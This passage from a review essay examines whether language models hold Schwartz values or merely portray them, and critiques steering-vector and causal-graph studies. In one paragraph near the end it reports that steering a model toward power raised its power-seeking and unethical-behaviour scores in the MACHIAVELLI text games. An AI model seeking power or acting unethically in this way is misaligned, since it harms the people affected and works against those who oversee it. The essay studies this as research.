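### Portraying a value and having it

A model can portray a value if, when told to be a person with that value, it answers and chooses as that person would. Yehudai and colleagues provide good evidence that models can do this, at least in questionnaires. Each of their seven models played ten kinds of person, each with a different dominant value, including the opposites power and universalism. If playing a person with a value were enough to have it, each model would have ten dominant values at once, many of them in conflict. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal psychology.

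A model has a value in the sense the motivational account requires only if, without an assigned role, its choices favour that value across many situations and mainly sacrifice opposing values. The Alignment Forum rankings are some evidence that some models have steady priorities. No study of models without an assigned role shows that they mainly sacrifice opposing values, and the agents' high scores for both security and self-direction are mild evidence against this.

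A value map depends on differences between runs, which the value prompts create and repeated runs without a role lack. The contrast between the value-map scores of 74 to 88 and the poor Q-sort results therefore does not show that models portray values well but have none.

The distinction is also less sharp than it seems, because the helpful assistant that answers when no role is assigned is a character that developers have trained. For a model, having a value may just mean portraying it by default. Even so, a default value should persist when the topic, wording or software changes, while an assigned one should disappear when the instruction is removed. The large shift in Claude Sonnet 4.6's conformity ranking is a reason to doubt that its priorities are this stable, although people also follow rules more closely at work than at home.

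A direct test would record the actions of one model, given no role, in many situations and correlate how far those actions serve each value. Koo and colleagues did something similar with people's private messages. To avoid relying on a language model that knows Schwartz's theory, the test would need outcomes that require little interpretation, such as how much money the model spends on safety checks or whether it departs from a procedure to try something new. If the circle extends to the model's own choices, these measures should rise together for neighbouring values and move in opposite directions for opposing ones.

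## Whether steering one value moves the others

Researchers can raise one value inside a language model and see whether its neighbours on the circle rise and its opposites fall. In the most detailed test so far, some methods produced this pattern, at least relative to their average effect on all values, while others raised the chosen value without producing it. The pattern may also come from the meaning of the texts researchers use to locate each value inside the model.

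### How activation steering works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and later layers use them to work out the next token. To steer a model toward tradition, for example, researchers collect pairs of answers, one that expresses tradition and one that doesn't. They run both kinds through the model, record the activations at one layer and subtract one average from the other:

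*v* = mean activation (answers expressing the value) − mean activation (other answers)

The result is called a steering vector or direction. When the model answers a new question, the researchers add a multiple of it to the activations at that layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original activation and α sets the strength. The prompt stays the same.

Steering is an intervention, so it can show causation, which correlations between answers can't. If a model's ratings for tradition and conformity rise together across runs, a persona in the prompt may have raised both. But when researchers add the tradition vector, change nothing else, and see conformity rise, the vector must be the cause. The vector may, however, contain more than tradition.

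### Twenty directions

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built 26,428 examples covering Schwartz's nineteen values and a twentieth, objectivity. Each example has a question, an answer that expresses the value and an answer meant to be neutral. Nearly 97 percent come from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used the supporting reason as the value-expressing answer. A language model wrote the neutral answer, for instance by objecting that a proposal would cost too much.

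From 200 examples per value, they found 20 directions, subtracted the average direction from each and computed the cosine between every pair. They compared these 190 cosines with a theoretical table that places the values at equal steps of 18 degrees in Schwartz's order. Two values *k* steps apart should then have the similarity

*T* = cos(18° × *k*)

A perfect circle has this pattern, as in the earlier derivation for anchored ratings.

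The study compares two families of steering methods. Difference-based methods start from the difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of answers. The simplest, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses the average difference described above. Sparse activation steering (SAS) first splits the activations into narrower features, using a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Output-trained methods instead adjust a vector, in any direction, until the model tends to choose the answer that expresses the value.

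The table shows the rank correlation between the 190 cosines and the theory. The gain is how many percentage points more often the model picked the answer expressing a value when steered toward that value. Both models are base models, which have had no instruction tuning.

| Method | Family | Qwen3.5 9B: match | Gain | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (raw activations) | | 0.22 | | 0.24 | |
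| SAS | Difference-based | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | Difference-based | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | Difference-based | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | Difference-based | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | Output-trained | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | Output-trained | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | Output-trained | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

The difference-based methods recovered part of the circle on both models, while the output-trained methods recovered almost none. The reported *p*-values, as low as 10⁻¹³, again assume that the pairs are independent. Still, matches near 0.5 in two model families are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives no comparable figure for people, whose answers also fit an ideal circle only roughly, so it is harder to judge whether 0.51 is high.

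To check whether the wording of the examples could explain the circle, Abootorabi and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every question and both of its answers. The match for CAA stayed at 0.46 on Qwen and went from 0.50 to 0.49 on Llama. The circle therefore doesn't depend on particular phrases, but it could still reflect the meaning of the examples, which paraphrasing preserves.

The labels are a bigger concern, because if crowdworkers often gave an argument two neighbouring labels, that alone would make the directions for those values similar. The roughly 25,500 examples came from a collection of 9,324 arguments, so many arguments must appear under several values. The researchers repeated the analysis on a set in which about half the examples had a single label. On Qwen, the match fell from 0.46 to 0.33 for CAA and from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS. The match for raw activations also fell,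 from 0.22 to 0.12, so the different mix of examples may explain some of the drop. The circle might weaken further if every example had a single label.

### A weaker circle after instruction tuning

The circle was much weaker in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5 9B. The match was 0.24 for CAA, about half the base model's figure, and 0.33 for SAS, about two thirds of it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for another theory of morality. Across 14 models, the arrangement of moral concepts emerged during training on ordinary text, and later training changed parts of it.

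Questionnaire answers seem to change in the opposite way. In the study by Song and colleagues, instruction tuning tightened the clusters of PVQ ratings. That study used other models and didn't measure the order around the circle, but the contrast suggests that tidier questionnaire answers don't necessarily come from a tidier arrangement inside the model.

The comparison is also weak evidence for the wording account. A base model only continues text and has no consistent character, so it is a poor candidate for having values. If the circle inside a model came from its motives, we would expect it to be stronger in the assistant than in the base model.

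### The transfer matrix

Abootorabi and colleagues then steered the model toward each value in turn and tested it on the other 19. In each question, the model chose between an answer expressing the tested value and a neutral one. Each entry in the transfer matrix is the change in accuracy on the column's value when the model is steered toward the row's value.

The raw entries are hard to compare. Some vectors change answers on every value, which raises a whole row, and some values are easy to raise, which lifts a whole column. The researchers therefore subtracted the row and column means. In the usual form of this correction,

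residual = entry − row mean − column mean + overall mean

Suppose steering toward achievement raises scores by 10 points on average across all values, benevolence scores rise by 8 points on average across all steering targets, and the overall average rise is 9 points. If steering toward achievement raises benevolence by 5 points, the residual is 5 − 10 − 8 + 9 = −4, meaning that benevolence rose 4 points less than expected from these averages.

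To test whether transfer follows the circle, the researchers averaged the residuals at each of the ten possible distances between values and scored how consistently the averages fell as distance increased. A score of 1 means they fell at every step. The difference-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. The output-trained methods scored 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama.

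Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that steering with the difference-based methods lifts compatible values and suppresses opposing ones. But as the example shows, a negative residual doesn't mean that the model chose the opposing value less often than it did without steering. The alternative answer was also meant to be neutral, so the model never faced the kind of choice the motivational account is about, in which it has to give up one value for another.

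Individual entries are also noisy, because each column is based on about 20 held-out questions, a tenth of the 200 examples per value.

They also report that a method's match with the circle predicts its transfer better than its gain on the chosen value does. On one measure of transfer, the correlations were 0.84 for the match and 0.78 for the gain. This difference is too small to mean much with 14 data points (seven methods on two models), though it was larger on a second measure.

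### Why the two results go together

The transfer result might seem to confirm the circle independently, because it uses the model's choices and not the cosines between directions. A simple model shows why the two may be nearly the same result. Suppose that the model picks the answer expressing value *j* more often the further its activations extend along direction *v*ⱼ. Adding the vector for value *i* then changes its choices on value *j* in proportion to *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ. If *m* is the average direction, subtracting the row and column means leaves

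(*v*ᵢ − *m*) · (*v*ⱼ − *m*)

Apart from the scaling of the vectors, this is the centred similarity that the researchers had already compared with the circle. If the directions form a circle, the transfer would therefore form one too, even without a further mechanism that trades values off against each other.

Real models may not be this simple, especially when they write their own answers. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward behaviours such as thoroughness and concision, and another model scored the resulting text on 67 behaviours. Side effects were common, but the similarity between two directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects.

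Many of the side effects were also lopsided. When two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of pairs. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Distances on a circle can't produce this asymmetry. Most of these behaviours concern style rather than values, so the result doesn't refute the value circle, but it suggests that transfer might look different if the models wrote full answers instead of choosing between two options.

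Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, describe a system that adapts written advice to a user's values. It steers toward only two values at a time and relies on their reasoning that each will also move the response toward compatible values and away from opposing ones. Their 1,501 requests for advice would be suitable for testing this, because each involves two values from different higher-order groups.

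*VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that when models had to express two opposed Schwartz values at once, they tended to favour one of them. For example, conformity dominated hedonism. This fits the idea that opposed values compete, but if the values formed a perfect circle and were equally strong, neither would consistently dominate.

### Steering without the circle

The output-trained vectors count against the idea that a model's choices depend on the circle. On Qwen, OPT raised the chosen value by 9.6 points and SphericalSteer by 9.4, though their matches with the circle were 0.11 and 0.40. On Llama, three of the difference-based methods steered more than twice as well as any output-trained one. But COLD-Steer gained slightly more than ODESteer, though its match with the circle was −0.04 and ODESteer's was 0.31.

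The similarity between two steering vectors may be a poor guide to their effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that part of a steering vector can have no effect on the output, so very different vectors can steer a model in similar ways. They used two methods to extract vectors for traits such as politeness. The cosines between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the text differed little. This result is less striking if neither vector had much effect, since their effects would then look alike anyway.

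Extra components that have no effect can't fully explain why the cosines between output-trained vectors look disordered. If they did, the vectors' transfer would still follow the circle, and it didn't.

The output-trained vectors may instead reflect a shortcut based on the answers' style and length. In most examples, a person wrote the value-expressing answer and a language model wrote the neutral one, which was also longer on average (27 tokens against 22). A vector that made short, human-sounding answers more likely would raise the model's score on every value. Subtracting the row and column means would remove nearly the whole effect and leave no circle. The paraphrased examples remove much of this cue, but the researchers used them only to recompute the directions, not to repeat the transfer test.

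If a shortcut doesn't explain the result, the result counts against the motivational account, because it would mean that a model can express one value more often without treating that value's neighbours and opposites any differently. Even then, the vector might change the model's choices without changing its priorities, much as a payment can make someone volunteer more without making them kinder.

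### Causal graphs of values

In an earlier study, *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for links between values without assuming that they form a circle. They asked two small models yes-or-no questions about 17 values, and varied the answers by giving the models invented roles and by strongly amplifying single features from a sparse autoencoder. An algorithm searched the resulting 2,525 sets of scores for values that stay correlated when it holds other values constant. It then drew a causal graph, with arrows from each value to those it seems to influence.

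For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o draw a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory and common sense. They then changed one value at a time, using new roles and questions, and counted how often the other values changed. A good graph should link the value they changed to the values that changed with it, and not to the rest.

| What varied | Graph from the model's answers: linked values | Unlinked values | GPT-4o's graph: linked values | Unlinked values |
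|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, roles | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2B, features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, roles | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, features | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Values that were linked in GPT-4o's graph changed less often than unlinked values, so the graph predicted the changes worse than chance. The graphs from the models' own answers predicted them better, but the difference was clear only in the last row.

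Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures differ significantly from those of humans, but no people took part, so the study shows only that the models' structures differ from the one GPT-4o drew. Of the 17 values, only achievement shares its name with one of Schwartz's ten, and the others include anxiety disorder and social cynicism. Schwartz's theory also doesn't specify which values cause which. The count doesn't distinguish rises from falls, so it can't show whether values oppose each other.

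When each model drew its own causal graph of the values, that graph also predicted the changes less well than the graph derived from its answers. If a model's answers simply followed relations of meaning that it can state, its own graph should have predicted them well. However, these are small models from 2024 and may just have been bad at drawing graphs.

### The model's own values and prompted values

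A steering vector can be computed from answers a model gives with or without an instruction to prioritise a value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compares the two kinds of vector for Schwartz's ten original values. The researchers had models answer 26,334 real user requests under both conditions, and GPT-4o-mini judged which answers expressed the value. The difference between the average activations gave two vectors per value, one prompted and one "intrinsic".

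For each value, the researchers then computed a shared axis, which captures what the two vectors have in common, and a difference axis, which captures how they differ. In Qwen2.5 7B, a two-dimensional map of the ten shared axes kept 72.5 percent of their variance, and values from the same higher-order group tended to lie close together. The difference axes did not form a circle.

A flat map would retain only about 22 percent of the variance of ten unrelated directions, so the shared axes do lie close to a plane. But lying close to a plane doesn't put them in Schwartz's order. The ten values' fit to his circle was 0.29 in this model, compared with 0.23 for random directions and 0.17 for shuffled names. In the other two models, it was 0.24 and 0.25, almost the same as for random directions.

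The difference axes may lack a circle because they mostly reflect compliance with the prompt. Subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one gave similar directions for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. Adding the part these directions share also made models somewhat better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translations, a task unrelated to Schwartz's values. A value prompt therefore seems both to activate something the model also uses when it expresses the value unprompted and to make the model more compliant.

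This makes it even harder to distinguish portraying a value from having it, but "intrinsic" is too strong a word for the unprompted vectors. Answers that express tradition will often be responses to questions about families, festivals or religion, so the tradition vector may partly represent the topic of the conversation rather than the model's own priorities.

### What the directions contain

The words that a vector makes more likely support this concern. In *Dual Mechanisms*, the intrinsic vector for hedonism raises the likelihood of "delicious", "cozy" and "fun", and the prompted vector for power raises that of "influence" and "authority". Vectors from English text also raised the matching scores on Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean versions of the PVQ, by 1.3 to 2.7 points on a six-point scale. So the vectors aren't tied to English words, but meaning also carries over between languages.

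Adding such a vector may therefore work much like a value anchor prompt, but without adding any text. The vector would introduce ideas associated with the value, and the model would answer accordingly. Both the directions and the transfer could then follow the circle because texts about neighbouring values have similar content.

A useful control would be to embed the same pairs of answers with an ordinary embedding model, take the same differences and compare them with the circle. If the match were also about 0.5, the language model's activations would contain no more of the circle than the text does, whereas a much lower match would suggest that the model adds to what is in the text. Abootorabi and colleagues report only the match for the model's raw activations, which already contain part of the circle.

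The strongest evidence that steering affects more than answers about values comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that score how far a player seeks power and behaves unethically. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* reports that steering Qwen2.5 7B toward power raised both scores and steering it toward benevolence lowered them. The motivational account predicts this result because benevolence and power lie on opposing sides of the circle.

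However, a single direction from good to bad behaviour would also produce this result. Training rewards models for being helpful and discourages them from being harmful, and benevolence and power are near opposite ends of that scale. Stimulation and tradition would be a better pair to test, because neither is plainly more virtuous. If steering toward stimulation made a model less likely to follow custom in such games, and steering toward tradition made it less likely to seek novelty, a preference for good behaviour could not easily explain the result.
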